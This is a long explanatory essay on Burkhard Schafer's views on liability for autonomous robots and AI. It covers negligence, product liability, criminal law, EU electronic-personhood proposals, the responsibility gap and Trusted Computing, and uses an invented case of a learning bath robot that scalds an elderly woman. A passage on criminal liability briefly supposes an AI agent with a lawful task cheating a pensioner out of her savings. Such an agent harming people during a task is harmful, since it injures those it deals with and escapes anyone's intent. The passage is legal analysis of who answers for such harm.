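# Burkhard Schafer on civil and criminal liability for autonomous systems and robots

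## Who is Burkhard Schafer, and what does the law ask when a machine causes harm?

Burkhard Schafer is Professor of Computational Legal Theory at the University of Edinburgh. Part of his work concerns liability for autonomous systems, meaning machines or programs that select and carry out actions without a human directing each one. When such a machine injures somebody, a court may have to decide whether the designer, the operator (the person or firm that runs or remotely controls it) or the user is legally responsible. Liability can be civil, which means paying compensation to the victim, or criminal, which means conviction and punishment by the state.

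Schafer comes from Germany and studied theory of science, logic, theoretical linguistics, philosophy and law at Mainz, Munich, Florence and Lancaster, according to Edinburgh Law School's *Professor Burkhard Schafer*. The University of Graz's *CV Burkhard Schafer* says he has taught at Edinburgh since 1996, has held his chair since 2010, and has been consulted by the British government on regulating automated vehicles. He also co-founded SCRIPT, the law school's centre for intellectual property and technology law. His Edinburgh profile calls him its director, but a more recent page, Edinburgh Law School's *Dr Lachlan D. Urquhart*, lists Urquhart as co-director, so Schafer is at most one of its directors. Both men were investigators in the governance project of the UK's Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme, which had £3.2 million and ran from 2020 to 2024. According to Edinburgh Law School's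 *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Governance and Regulation*, Schafer's role was to explore how such systems can embody legal norms and human values, and to map the available forms of governance to anticipate new harms.

### Old problems in new variants

In a 2023 interview with the University of Graz, where he was a visiting fellow, Schafer advised young researchers not to tie themselves to one technology. He said he had lived through at least one "AI winter", a period when enthusiasm and money for AI dry up. Everyone was excited about AI when he was a student, but by the time he was looking for work, whole research groups had stopped calling their work AI. He worries about job advertisements for specialists in "blockchain and the law" or the law of large language models, because the field may have moved on before the project ends.

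Schafer's career advice reflects his view that technology changes much faster than people do, so the problems it creates are mostly "new variants of age-old concerns". He describes law as "a collective memory of conflict resolution strategies", which lawyers neglect at their peril.

Scots law has a case that shows how the method would work for liability, though the interview is not about that subject. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), May Donoghue fell ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle that, she said, had a decomposed snail in it. A friend had bought the drink, so she had no contract with the café owner or the manufacturer. The glass was dark, so neither she nor the café owner could see inside. The House of Lords held that a manufacturer owes a duty of care to the eventual consumer when nobody is likely to inspect the product before it reaches them. Shops and buyers can't inspect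 the inside of a neural network either, so a court would hardly need a new doctrine to find that the network's maker owes the buyer a duty of care.

Old solutions help only where the new dispute resembles an old one in the respect that mattered. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) leaves open whether autonomous robots require changes to our concepts or just technical adjustments, but notes that most jurisdictions already have a sophisticated system of civil and criminal liability. Deaths caused by machines are not new either. *The Self-Driving Car* (McLachlan, Kyrimi and colleagues, 2022), a literature review that Schafer co-wrote, recalls Robert Williams, a Ford worker in Detroit who was killed in January 1979 by the one-tonne transfer cart of a parts-retrieval robot. But in *Beyond the Hype* (2019), the slides for a talk on liability, Schafer asks whether AI is "only business as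 usual" and answers "Not quite".

The American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig wrote in the late 1990s that "code is law", meaning that software constrains what people can do online much as legal rules do. In the Graz interview, Schafer prefers "code as law", because code counts as law only if people decide that it should. He compares turning a legal rule into code to translating it, since some of the meaning gets lost and the translators add nuances of their own. Schafer does not discuss liability at this point, but his point can be applied to it. If a robot permits something dangerous because an engineer turned a safety rule into software badly, somebody chose to express the rule that way, and a court can ask whether the choice was careless.

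Schafer's views on liability itself are scattered. He gave the legal publisher LexisNexis an interview on robots and civil liability, but only the questions are available without a subscription. They include whether "robot" has a recognised definition, whether makers of component parts or software are likely to be liable, whether the existing framework has gaps, and whether insurance is available. Coursalytics' *Burkhard Schafer* lists recorded talks he has given, including "Robot Rights" and "AI Beyond the Hype: Benefits, Challenges and Liabilities". He also organised an undergraduate course, the University of Edinburgh's *Robotics and the Law* (2018), which covered liability, responsibility and legal personality (the capacity to hold rights and duties in law) and had Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot* on its reading list. The 2019 slides are public and are a useful guide to what he thinks is difficult,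 although their bullet points list his topics without his arguments.

### An invented case

Suppose an 84-year-old woman in Edinburgh has a home-care robot that runs her bath. One company designed and built the robot. A care company operates it and receives its alerts at an office. The woman and her son, who lives with her, both use the robot and give it instructions.

The robot adapts to its household. The woman has complained all winter that her bath is too cold, so the robot has gradually run it hotter. The son has switched off the temperature warning because the noise annoyed him. One evening the robot fills the bath at 60 degrees, and the woman steps in and suffers deep burns to both legs.

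### Negligence

Negligence is civil liability for harming someone by failing to take the reasonable care owed to them. Scots lawyers class it under delict, and English lawyers under tort. The woman must prove that, more likely than not, the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it by taking less care than a reasonable person would have taken in the same position, and that the breach caused her injury. The harm must also have been foreseeable, meaning that a reasonable person could have anticipated harm of that kind.

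Duty is the easiest element to establish. The designer owes one under *Donoghue*, and the care company owes one because it took on the elderly mother's care. Her son is a less obvious defendant, since relatives have no general duty to protect each other from accidents. But he actively disabled a safety warning in a house where she takes baths, and a court could well find that he owed her a duty of care in doing so.

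To prove breach, she needs to show what each of them should have done. What they were thinking hardly matters. Kingston's *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* (2018) cites a standard American handbook for the principle that "conduct is everything". A reasonable designer would probably have set a maximum temperature that the robot could not learn to exceed. Her lawyers would not have to invent a benchmark, because British safety guidance already sets a 44-degree limit for vulnerable people's baths in care settings, and an international standard, ISO 13482, covers the safety of personal care robots. Technical standards were Schafer's subject in Graz, where he called them a bit of a blind spot in legal education and research. Against the care company, she would try to prove that it received alerts and did not act on them, or that nobody had checked the robot for months. Against her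 son, she would argue that any sensible person knows what a temperature warning is for.

The robot's learning first becomes a problem for her when she has to prove causation, which means showing that she would not have been scalded but for the breach. The robot's behaviour had changed since it left the factory, because of her complaints, her son's instructions and perhaps an update from the care company. An expert may be unable to tell which of these led it to run a bath at 60 degrees, and if the robot has gone on learning since the accident, testing it now may show very little. Schafer lists the sources of this difficulty in his slides: a lot of code from different places, the combination of code with training data, and the opacity of the neural network.

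He also lists "autonomy and break of causal chain". Courts treat some later events, typically another person's free and deliberate act, as breaking the causal link between earlier carelessness and the harm. The designer might argue that the robot's choice of temperature broke the link here. That argument looks weak in this case, because the designer built the robot to adapt to the household. But it is close to the root of the alleged responsibility gap, the idea that a learning machine may cause harm for which no human can fairly be held responsible.

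Ryan Calo, an American scholar of robotics law, focuses on foreseeability. He told the Stanford Center for Internet and Society that if a robot behaves in a way that no one intended or foresaw, the result may be "a victim with no perpetrator". How often this would happen depends on how precisely the defendant must have foreseen the accident. An Edinburgh case, *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), suggests that the defendant need not have foreseen it very precisely. Post Office workers had left a manhole open with paraffin lamps around it. While two boys were playing there, a lamp fell into the hole, and an explosion that nobody could have expected badly burned one of them. The House of Lords still found for the boy, because burns from a paraffin lamp were foreseeable even if the explosion was not. By the same reasoning, the designer of a robot that runs baths can foresee scalds, and it matters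 little that no engineer could have predicted how a winter of complaints would lead to this particular bath. Calo's worry is serious for harms of a surprising *kind*, but fewer accidents involve such harms than the unpredictability of learning machines might suggest.

The woman was herself a user, and her own conduct counts too. If she ignored steam rising from the water, the court can reduce her damages by the share of blame it assigns to her.

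### Product liability and strict liability

Strict liability does not depend on proof of fault. The form most likely to help the woman is product liability, which makes a producer liable for harm that a defective product causes. Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, she must prove a defect, damage, and a causal link between the two, and the producer cannot defend itself by showing that it was careful. A product is defective if it is less safe than people generally have a right to expect. A bath robot that can scald its user would seem to be defective.

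Under this route, the producer, here the designer, can be held liable. The care company can be liable only in special circumstances, for instance if it imported the robot or sold it under its own brand, and the son cannot be liable.

Because the robot learns, its producer has two possible defences. The producer can try to show that the defect was not there when it supplied the robot, since the robot ran safe baths in the autumn. The claimant's lawyers would reply that the robot had lacked a limit on what it could learn from the start, and that this was the defect. The producer can also plead that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow producers to discover the defect. That is hard to believe of a danger as familiar as hot water, but the defence could succeed with stranger failures. If the fault lay in an update delivered over the internet, the case also raises Kingston's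 question of whether a program is a product at all, or a service to which only negligence applies.

The European Union has changed its rules on these points, but the changes do not apply in Great Britain. A 2024 directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes a product's ability to keep learning relevant to whether it is defective. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely.

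Even so, a claimant under product liability has to prove something about the inside of the machine, or at least about how safe it should have been. Other kinds of strict liability depend on a person's role. Employers are liable for their employees' negligence at work, so if someone in the care company's office ignored an alert, the company pays even if its managers did nothing wrong. Keepers of certain dangerous animals are liable for the injuries those animals cause. British law has no general rule of this kind for robots. If Parliament made one for the operators of care robots, the woman would only have to prove that the robot scalded her and that the company operated it, not why the water was hot. But a company that did everything properly would also have to pay, and it would want insurance. Schafer mentions mandatory insurance in brackets in his slides, and asks where insurers can best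 use their power. He also asks what happens to "unowned AIs". If the care company went bankrupt and the robot carried on running baths, there might be no operator to hold liable.

### Criminal liability

A prosecutor has to prove more than the woman does, and prove it beyond reasonable doubt. Most serious crimes require both prohibited conduct and mens rea, a mental element such as intention, recklessness or criminal negligence. The robot is not a plausible defendant, which leaves the people involved. Gless, Silverman and Weigend argue in *If Robots Cause Harm, Who Is to Blame?* that robots are currently unsuitable for punishment, mainly because they cannot conceive of themselves as morally responsible agents.

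Nobody in the example meant to burn her, so the likely charge in Scotland would be culpable and reckless conduct, which requires a much graver disregard of danger than the ordinary carelessness that is enough for damages. The prosecutor would look for evidence against the designer such as a test report that showed overheated baths and a manager's decision to sell the robot anyway. The best evidence against the care company's staff would be an alert that someone read, understood and ignored. Switching off the warning was probably foolish but not criminal, unless the son already knew that the baths were getting dangerously hot.

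A robot's ability to learn complicates criminal liability more than civil liability. No person decided on a bath at 60 degrees, so the prosecutor must prove that whoever released the robot or left it running was reckless about the risk when they made that earlier decision. The more surprising the robot's behaviour, the harder this is to prove.

The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 avoids part of this difficulty. Under the Act, an employer commits an offence if it exposes members of the public to risks from its business that it could reasonably have prevented. The prosecutor does not need to prove mens rea, and the company must show that it did all that was reasonably practicable. The care company probably has more reason to fear this charge than any other.

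### Getting at the evidence

Schafer names four areas where the law would have to change: evidence and procedure, the preservation of data, insurance, and the standard of care. He does not list a new kind of defendant. The first two areas concern proof, which is the woman's problem in the bath case. She has plausible legal claims but may still lose because she cannot show what happened inside the robot.

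Her lawyers would want to see the software, and the manufacturer would call it a trade secret. Schafer suggests that intellectual property law may offer lessons, presumably because courts in disputes over copied software already have ways of examining confidential code. He also asks who counts as an expert on such a system, and whether the law of delict needs explainable AI, meaning systems whose outputs people can trace to reasons. For comparison, he looks at the EU's data protection rules.

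Schafer borrows ideas for preserving data from other industries. He notes that financial firms already have to keep a "snapshot" of data and code under EU markets law, aircraft carry black boxes, and drug companies monitor their products after sale. If the bath robot had stored a copy of its software and settings every night, an expert could run the version from the evening of the accident with and without the care company's update. Schafer ends his slides with the harder question of how long an AI remains "the same" AI through updates, patches and learning. Even with a perfect record of every change to the robot, a court would still have to decide how many changes it takes before the manufacturer is no longer answerable for what the robot does.

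## Should the robot itself be liable, and does its autonomy leave nobody responsible?

The woman with the scalded legs could sue a designer, a care company or her own son. In 2016 Mady Delvaux, a Luxembourg member of the European Parliament, suggested that the law might one day allow people to sue the robot too.

### What the European Parliament proposed

Delvaux drafted the *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2016) for the Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee. She argued that the traditional rules would fail once robots made their own decisions, because those rules would not identify who ought to pay. Her main remedy was strict liability. An injured person would have to prove only the damage and a causal link to the robot's behaviour, whereas product liability also requires proof of a defect.

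Delvaux was less clear about who would pay. She wanted the people involved to be less liable the more autonomous the robot was, and more liable the more they had instructed it or the longer they had spent "educating" it. This creates an odd incentive, since a designer could reduce its own liability by giving the robot more autonomy. It also fits badly with strict liability, which was supposed to spare the claimant from investigating what the robot had learned and from whom, because somebody has to find that out to divide the blame. Perhaps Delvaux meant the defendants to argue about it among themselves after paying the victim.

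Producers would have to insure their robots, much as car owners insure cars, and a fund would pay for accidents that no policy covered. People who contributed to a robot's fund could have their liability for property damage, but not for injury, limited to the amount in the fund. Each robot would have a registration number, so that anyone dealing with it could look up its fund. Delvaux also envisaged customers paying robots for their services, with the money going into the fund. Her last option was to make the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", with rights and obligations, including the obligation to make good any damage they caused.

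These were options to be explored by the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation. The European Parliament adopted *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* in February 2017 by more than three votes to one, but its members had toned the draft down. They left the Commission to choose between strict liability and a "risk management" approach, which looks for the person who was able to minimise the risk instead of the person who was careless. They also dropped the idea that a robot's autonomy reduces other people's responsibility. In the adopted version, more autonomy and longer training both make the trainer *more* responsible. Electronic persons became a possibility "in the long run", with no mention of rights, and the members added that, at least for now, a human must be responsible and not a robot.

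### A tool of convenience

Most of the press coverage was about the electronic persons. James Vincent of The Verge, a technology news site, interviewed Delvaux and Schafer in January 2017, a few weeks before the vote. A blog has reposted his article as Vincent's *How Giving Robots Personhood Could Make Creators and Users Accountable*. In it, Delvaux insists that robots "are not humans and will never be humans", and says her committee had in mind something like the legal personality of companies.

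Schafer thought using the phrase "electronic personhood" had been a mistake because it makes readers think of a human rights argument in which robots deserve recognition. Lawyers, he said, think of legal personality as "a tool of convenience". Companies have it because "it just makes certain things easier", not because they deserve it. For instance, a supplier can sign one contract with a company instead of one with each of its ten thousand shareholders.

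At least one objection to the proposal supports his complaint about the phrase. Out-Law News quoted a warning that giving person status to something without life or consciousness would probably demote humankind "to the rank of a machine". Companies have long been legal persons despite having neither life nor consciousness, and this has not lowered the status of humans.

Schafer gave the example of a disabled person who relies on a home robot that monitors their diet, notices that there are too few vegetables in the house, and orders some. He wanted the order to create a valid contract, so that the grocer could not say "I negotiated with a machine so the contract's not valid". He said it would then be easier to give the robot legal personality "in a purely technical sense".

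A contract with the grocer needs at least two parties who have agreed to something, and the user may not have known that the robot was ordering anything. If the robot is a legal person, it could be a party itself, as Schafer's wording suggests, but then it would owe the price and need a bank account. Alternatively, it could act as the user's agent, like a human assistant who shops for an employer. The contract would then be between the user and the grocer, and the user would owe the price. Agency law also has rules for when the robot orders far too much food. The outcome depends on whether the robot had authority to place the order, or appeared to the shop to have it. Schafer did not go into this detail, but treating the robot as an agent looks much more useful than treating it as a party.

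The law can also reach the same result without making the robot a person. Schafer mentioned that lawyers in the 1990s debated similar plans for "intelligent agents", programs that handled contracts, and dropped them as "overkill". American law, for example, doesn't need to treat such programs as people to let them form contracts. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that nearly all the states have adopted, two parties' programs can form a contract even if no human knew about it or reviewed the terms. When something goes wrong, courts can look to the people behind the programs. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), trading programs had exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. To decide whether one side had knowingly exploited the other's mistake, Singapore's highest court examined what the programmer had known when writing the program. Schafer added,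 however, that the law might in future allow machines to do some things that only humans can do by default.

None of this is a reason to make a robot pay compensation. Schafer's example is about whether a contract is valid, which is a different problem from the one in the bath case. If the woman won a judgment against her robot, the designer, the care company or an insurer would have to provide the money. A fund made up of their contributions could pay her without anyone calling the robot a person. If suing the robot *replaced* suing the designer, she could be worse off, because the designer would owe her nothing beyond what it had paid into the fund. Delvaux's draft avoided the worst of this by keeping injury claims unlimited.

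The comparison with companies also has a weak point. Maastricht University's *The timeline of e-personhood* (2019) describes an open letter in which AI experts from several EU countries objected to electronic persons on legal and ethical grounds, arguing among other things that a company has people who represent and direct it. A judgment against a company costs its shareholders money and worries its directors, who then have a reason to be more careful. A judgment against a robot gives nobody that reason unless some human stands to lose money, and the law could then make that human liable directly.

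### The responsibility gap

The proposal arose from the fear that if the robot is not responsible, nobody will be. The philosopher Andreas Matthias named this problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, where control means knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose freely between alternatives.

Matthias says the operating manual for an ordinary machine transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator, because it tells the operator what the machine will do. Even a candle has an implicit manual. You are responsible if you burn your house down while using a candle properly, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. Sometimes nobody is responsible. For example, a technician who steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with a signal that takes twenty minutes to arrive, is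 not to blame when it falls into a hole. Society absorbs that kind of loss through taxes or insurance.

On this view, learning machines make the Mars case common. They change the rules they act on after they leave the factory, so the manufacturer cannot describe in a manual what they will do. Nobody can look inside a neural network and read off what it has learned. A machine that learns by trial and error also has to make errors, so an error doesn't necessarily mean that anyone built it badly. Matthias imagines an advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, which learns that galloping saves its battery and runs into a small child. Neither the manufacturer nor the parents chose to make it gallop. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over such actions to be justly held responsible. He argues that society must either stop using learning machines, which he thinks is unrealistic,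 or accept this gap in responsibility.

Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together. They are better treated separately, because the principle about control is much more plausible for blame than for compensation.

The philosophers Lode Lauwaert and Ann-Katrien Oimann reject the principle as it applies to moral blame in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025). Their example is a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. The driver had no control over the car at that moment but knew of the risk and chose to drive, and they think that is enough for responsibility. They think the same of people who use a self-driving car or an autonomous weapon, who cannot predict the particular accident but know, or should know, what kinds of accident can happen. They concede that a gap in responsibility remains where the consequences really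 are unforeseeable.

They also separate the gap from two problems that people easily confuse with it, in which someone is to blame. In the first, you don't know who is responsible, as when you step in chewing gum and the person who dropped it is long gone. In the second, so many people may be responsible that it is hard to say how much each is to blame, as when the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. The bath case is mostly like the ferry, because three parties may have been careless and the woman has to prove whose carelessness heated the water.

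The epilepsy example shows that someone can be responsible without having control at the time. But I doubt it shows as much as Lauwaert and Oimann want, because the driver seems blameworthy for taking an *unreasonable* risk.

Somebody who uses a self-driving car that is safer than most human drivers takes a risk too, as everyone who drives to work does, but it seems harsh to blame the passenger if the car hits a cyclist. The law of negligence also excuses some small risks. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a batsman hit a cricket ball out of the ground and it struck a woman in the road. The club knew balls could leave the ground, since about six had done so in thirty years, but the House of Lords held that the risk of injury was too small for the club to be negligent. Some foreseeable harm is therefore nobody's fault, whether or not a robot is involved, but this gap in responsibility is narrower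 than the one Matthias describes.

For compensation, whether there is a responsibility gap depends largely on what the legislature decides. Strict liability does not depend on control. Negligence depends on whether someone was careless at any relevant point, including when they put the machine on sale. Matthias admits in a note that the maker of a learning lift might be responsible for selling it without proper warnings. He sets this aside as "a different point", but a court would treat it as nearly central.

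Schafer comes closest to addressing Matthias's argument in the Verge interview. He explained that the legislators were worried that robots might become so unpredictable that "they interrupt the chain of causal attribution". A company would then say that it could not have known that its self-learning system would make a car chase pedestrians off the street. Schafer did not say whether this excuse ought to succeed, and he does not appear to assess Matthias's argument by name in any freely available text. As he described it, though, the worry is about a defence that companies might raise, which a legislature can abolish.

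Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish gaps in blame from gaps in accountability, where nobody can explain to the victim or the public what happened. Even if an insurer could compensate the woman in full, she might never learn why her bath was at 60 degrees.

The case for a responsibility gap is stronger in criminal law, where strict liability for serious crimes would mean punishing people who did nothing wrong. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies Matthias's argument to AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. Users, developers and deployers all lack complete control over an agent, so it is hard to blame any one of them, and the agent itself has neither legal personality nor intent. The criminal law does not usually require complete control, however. In Britain, the owner of a dog that is dangerously out of control in a public place commits an offence, so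 the lack of control is part of the crime. Parliament could write a similar offence for people who set dangerous software running. But it would be a poor substitute for some charges, such as fraud. Nobody has committed fraud if an agent with a lawful task cheats a pensioner out of her savings and nobody intended or suspected it.

Liability is harder still to assign when an agent has no identifiable owner. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) points out that an owner may die while the agent keeps operating, or may hide behind anonymous shell companies. Schafer calls such agents "unowned AIs" in his slides. Legal personality might be convenient here, because a victim could at least sue an agent that had its own registered funds. But an owner who hides behind shell companies is unlikely to register the agent and pay into a fund for it.

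### What European law did instead

Schafer also co-wrote recommendations on redress with twelve others, as part of the ethical framework that AI4People, a European forum on the ethics of AI, published in 2018. Edinburgh Law School lists him as a member of the forum's expert group. He and his co-authors recommended that governments assess whether existing institutions, such as the civil courts, can deal with harm from AI, and that courts get the procedures and equipment to scrutinise algorithmic decisions. They wanted a mechanism for redress that clearly makes humans or organisations accountable, and compulsory liability insurance for some kinds of AI. Electronic persons are not among their twenty recommendations. Nobody can tell which proposals were Schafer's, but the emphasis on evidence and insurance matches his 2019 slides.

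The Commission never proposed electronic persons either. An expert group it had appointed concluded in 2019 that autonomous systems did not need legal personality for liability purposes. In October 2020 the Parliament came to agree, and asked for operators of high-risk AI systems to be strictly liable.

The Commission did not go that far. In September 2022 it proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would still have required fault but made the causal link easier to prove. Suppose the woman lived in Graz and could prove that the care company had carelessly installed an update. If the update had probably influenced the robot, the court could have presumed that it led to the scalding bath, and the company would have had to prove otherwise. *What's my role?* (2024) mentions a legal review which suggested that the proposal did not address the technical difficulty of identifying causes. That seems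 fair, since a presumption only determines who loses when nobody can find the cause. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year.

The new Product Liability Directive, which the Commission had proposed on the same day, became law in 2024 and treats software as a product. In the bath case, the manufacturer's defence that the robot was safe when it left the factory would fail if the defect came from software or updates that the manufacturer still controlled. Once the woman had presented enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court could order the manufacturer to disclose necessary and proportionate evidence, while protecting its trade secrets. If the manufacturer refused, the court would presume that the robot was defective.

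The court would also presume a defect if the robot obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use or broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. Such rules are multiplying, and *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* (Mahler, 2024) describes a new EU regulation on machinery that covers robots' autonomy and "self-evolving behaviour". Once the woman had established a defect, the court would presume that it caused her burns if burns are typical of that defect. The manufacturer could try to rebut each of these presumptions.

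In early December 2026 the 1985 rules still apply. Member states have until 9 December to bring the new directive into national law, and a robot already running baths in Graz will stay under the old rules even after that. The new directive also mainly covers manufacturers. Because the AI Liability Directive was withdrawn, a claim that the care company ran the robot carelessly depends on national law, and the woman has to prove causation by whatever means that law gives her.

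## Who answers when someone other than the user controls the machine?

The care company in the bath case can change the robot's software from its office, and the woman cannot refuse the change or see what it did. Schafer's most direct work on this kind of control concerns personal computers. Between 2009 and 2012 he wrote several papers with Yianna Danidou, a computer scientist doing a doctorate in law at Edinburgh, about Trusted Computing, which is hardware and software meant to make a computer more secure by restricting what its owner can change. "In Law We Trust?", the first of these papers, appeared in Gritzalis and Lopez's *Emerging Challenges for Security, Privacy and Trust* (2009), the proceedings of a security conference in Cyprus.

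### How Trusted Computing works

An industry group that included Intel, Microsoft, IBM and HP designed Trusted Computing around a chip on the computer's motherboard. The chip holds cryptographic keys that even the owner cannot read, and it keeps a record of the software that loads when the computer starts. Through "remote attestation", it can send another machine a signed report of what is running, and that machine can reject the connection if someone has altered the software. Some banking apps similarly won't open on a phone whose owner has modified the operating system.

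Danidou and Schafer (2011) explain in *Trusted Computing and the Digital Crime Scene* that engineers call a system trusted if it behaves as expected, even if its owner would like it to behave differently. Richard Stallman, who founded the Free Software Foundation, calls trusted computing "treacherous computing" because it could let software and media companies control people's computers and even delete files remotely. Supporters of the technology agree that owners lose some control, but they think this is an advantage because owners switch off security features and forget to install updates.

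According to *trusted computing*, a guide from the Canadian technology law clinic CIPPIC, manufacturers shipped computers with the feature switched off and let buyers decide whether to use it. But the clinic warned that buyers might eventually have to switch it on, because other computers would stop communicating with machines that lacked it. Danidou and Schafer expected the same. This has partly happened. Microsoft has officially required the chip for Windows 11 since 2021, although people can still install almost any program on a Windows computer.

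### Responsibility and liability

Criminals take over thousands of poorly secured computers and use them together, as a "botnet", to knock other people's websites offline. In 2007 a House of Lords committee considered whether the state, the users or the industry should prevent this. Danidou and Schafer discuss the drawbacks of each option. If taxpayers pay for internet security, they subsidise bad software, which is like building safer roads so that carmakers can spend less on brakes. Most users don't know enough to protect themselves. One respondent pointed out to the committee that nobody expects households to boil their tap water when the contamination is in the water company's pipes. That leaves the industry, which has the expertise, makes money from the internet and already operates across borders.

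Danidou and Schafer then separate the question of who should have the job of minimising harm, and the powers that job needs, from the question of who is legally liable if harm occurs anyway. The first is roughly a question of responsibility and the second of liability, though they do not always keep the words apart. A lifeguard, for example, is responsible for the swimmers in a pool even when nobody gets into trouble, but can be liable only once somebody has been hurt.

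Danidou and Schafer think that a software provider's legal responsibility has to match its power over users' machines. If a software company had to compensate everyone harmed by a botnet that exploited flaws in its programs, it would have a strong reason to write safer programs. But it would also need the power to force security features on its customers, since otherwise it would pay for their refusal to update. Trusted Computing moves a great deal of power from consumers and the state to software providers, and Danidou and Schafer conclude that this is acceptable only if legal responsibility moves with it.

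They also consider duties beyond compensation. They regard Trusted Computing as the outsourcing of a state function, and say that providers will become more like "special constables", who are volunteer police officers in Britain. A provider might have to preserve evidence on its customers' computers, report certain crimes, or even break its own security under a court order. They think a provider that broke its security under such an order would need legal protection against claims for harm caused by its cooperation.

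I find the link between power and responsibility persuasive, but it doesn't determine how much liability a provider should have. A provider that can install updates still can't stop every attack, and Danidou and Schafer accept that no system will be perfectly secure. Their principle is compatible with either a duty to take great care or a duty to pay for every successful attack.

### Trustmarks and the routes to compensation

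In *Legal Environments for Digital Trust*, Danidou and Schafer (2012) base their answer on trustmarks, the badges on shopping websites that certify a shop's security or privacy practices. A shop usually gets its badge by sending the certifier a satisfactory self-assessment. The certifier has little incentive to check the assessment thoroughly, because the shop can go to a less demanding one. Some shops with badges have sold or shared their customers' personal data without consent.

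A Trusted Computing chip gives a similar assurance to a machine. Suppose it malfunctions and certifies an infected computer as safe. Your computer accepts the certificate and sends over your bank details, and thieves empty your account. The thieves can't be found, so you'd like to sue whoever backed the certificate.

Contract law is unlikely to help, because your contract, if you have one, may be with somebody else. Even a provider's own customers may have contracts that exclude liability. Danidou and Schafer say that providers must choose between promising security, which exposes them to claims, and disclaiming it, which gives people less reason to adopt the product. They add in a footnote that contract claims over negligently designed software rarely succeed. Danidou objects to contract law more generally in her doctoral thesis, *Trusted computing or trust in computing?* (2017), for which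 Schafer was an adviser. She argues that it reduces complicated social relations to exchanges between two parties, whereas insecure computers also harm people who never agreed to anything.

Negligence does not require a contract, but Danidou and Schafer, drawing on Paolo Balboni's legal research on trustmarks, say that consumers still have very little chance of holding trustmark organisations liable under English or American law. One difficulty in Britain is that the consumer's loss is purely financial. Courts there seldom award damages for carelessness that causes only financial loss, unless the defendant took on some responsibility towards the claimant.

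A disclaimer can defeat such a claim. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), an advertising agency lost about £17,000 after relying on a bank's reference for one of its clients. The House of Lords accepted that a careless statement could make the speaker liable, but the bank had given its reference "without responsibility", so the agency recovered nothing. Danidou and Schafer find it paradoxical that trustmark organisations ask the public to rely on their word while refusing to accept liability for it. But a disclaimer did not protect the surveyor in *Smith v Eric S Bush* (1990), who had told a mortgage lender that a house needed no essential repairs. The buyer relied on the report, and the chimney later collapsed. The House of Lords thought the disclaimer unreasonable for an ordinary house purchase and held the surveyor liable to her.

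Danidou and Schafer want to extend Balboni's remedy, "reliance liability", to Trusted Computing. It comes from the EU's 1999 directive on electronic signatures, which made firms that issued certain certificates liable to anybody who reasonably relied on the certificates and lost money, unless the firm could prove that it had not been negligent. Liability is still based on fault, so a careful provider pays nothing, but the provider has to show what precautions it took, and the victim doesn't have to discover what it did wrong. They also want Trusted Computing to copy the dispute-settlement systems that come with some trustmarks, so that a victim would not always have to go to court.

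They consider Trusted Computing an even better candidate for reliance liability than trustmarks. A shopper decides whether to believe a badge, so a defendant can argue that this decision caused the loss, not the badge. Trusted Computing leaves the user less and less choice, so they think it removes the problem of an intervening cause.

However, the lack of choice could hurt the claimant. *Hedley Byrne* protects people who rely on what somebody tells them. You may not know that your computer received a certificate, so the provider could argue that you never relied on anything. A court might answer that you relied on the system as a whole, or that your computer relied on the certificate for you, but a statute would be safer, and Danidou and Schafer recommend legislation.

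Neither the 2011 nor the 2012 paper discusses product liability beyond comparing insecure software with unsafe water bottles. Product liability would not have helped much in this example, because even the new Product Liability Directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data but not purely financial loss, such as an emptied bank account.

### From computers to robots

Danidou and Schafer do not discuss robots, but their argument about power extends fairly naturally to the bath case. The care company can update the robot and the woman cannot, so the company should be responsible for testing its updates. She doesn't need reliance liability to recover for burns, because ordinary negligence already covers physical injury. But their model would help her by reversing the burden of proof, so that the company would have to show it had tested the update properly. She might still have to prove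 that the update made the water hotter.

Gerhard Wagner, a German scholar of liability law, reaches a similar conclusion about autonomous systems in *Robot Liability* (2019). The law has good reason to focus on the driver of an ordinary car, who decides how it behaves on the road. But the manufacturer of an autonomous machine decides in advance how it will behave, and the user may do little more than switch it on. Wagner therefore thinks liability should move towards manufacturers. Part of his reason is economic. Liability gives people an incentive to prevent accidents, which does no good if they are users who cannot change how the machine behaves.

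Wagner's argument depends on control through design, while Danidou and Schafer are mostly concerned with continuing access to the machine after sale. The two arguments can lead to different defendants. Wagner's still applies to a designer that never contacts the robot after selling it, because the designer's engineers decided what the robot could learn. If the care company replaces the designer's software with its own, the argument from continuing access applies to the care company.

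Danidou and Schafer also point out a drawback of making manufacturers liable. A designer who has to pay for every scald will want to stop customers from interfering with the robot. The designer might make the temperature warning impossible to switch off, which would have annoyed the son but could have prevented his mother's burns. The designer might also prevent an independent engineer from repairing the robot, or constantly collect data from the woman's bathroom. A temperature limit seems worth having, but the law should not accept every restriction just because a manufacturer says its liability requires it.

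### The knife in the locked chest

Remote control also makes it harder to prove who committed a crime. Danidou and Schafer begin their 2011 paper with a murder inquiry. The police find a bloody knife with the victim's DNA on the blade in a locked chest inside a locked room. Only the owner of the house has the keys, and nobody has tampered with the locks, so the owner clearly needs to explain how the knife got there.

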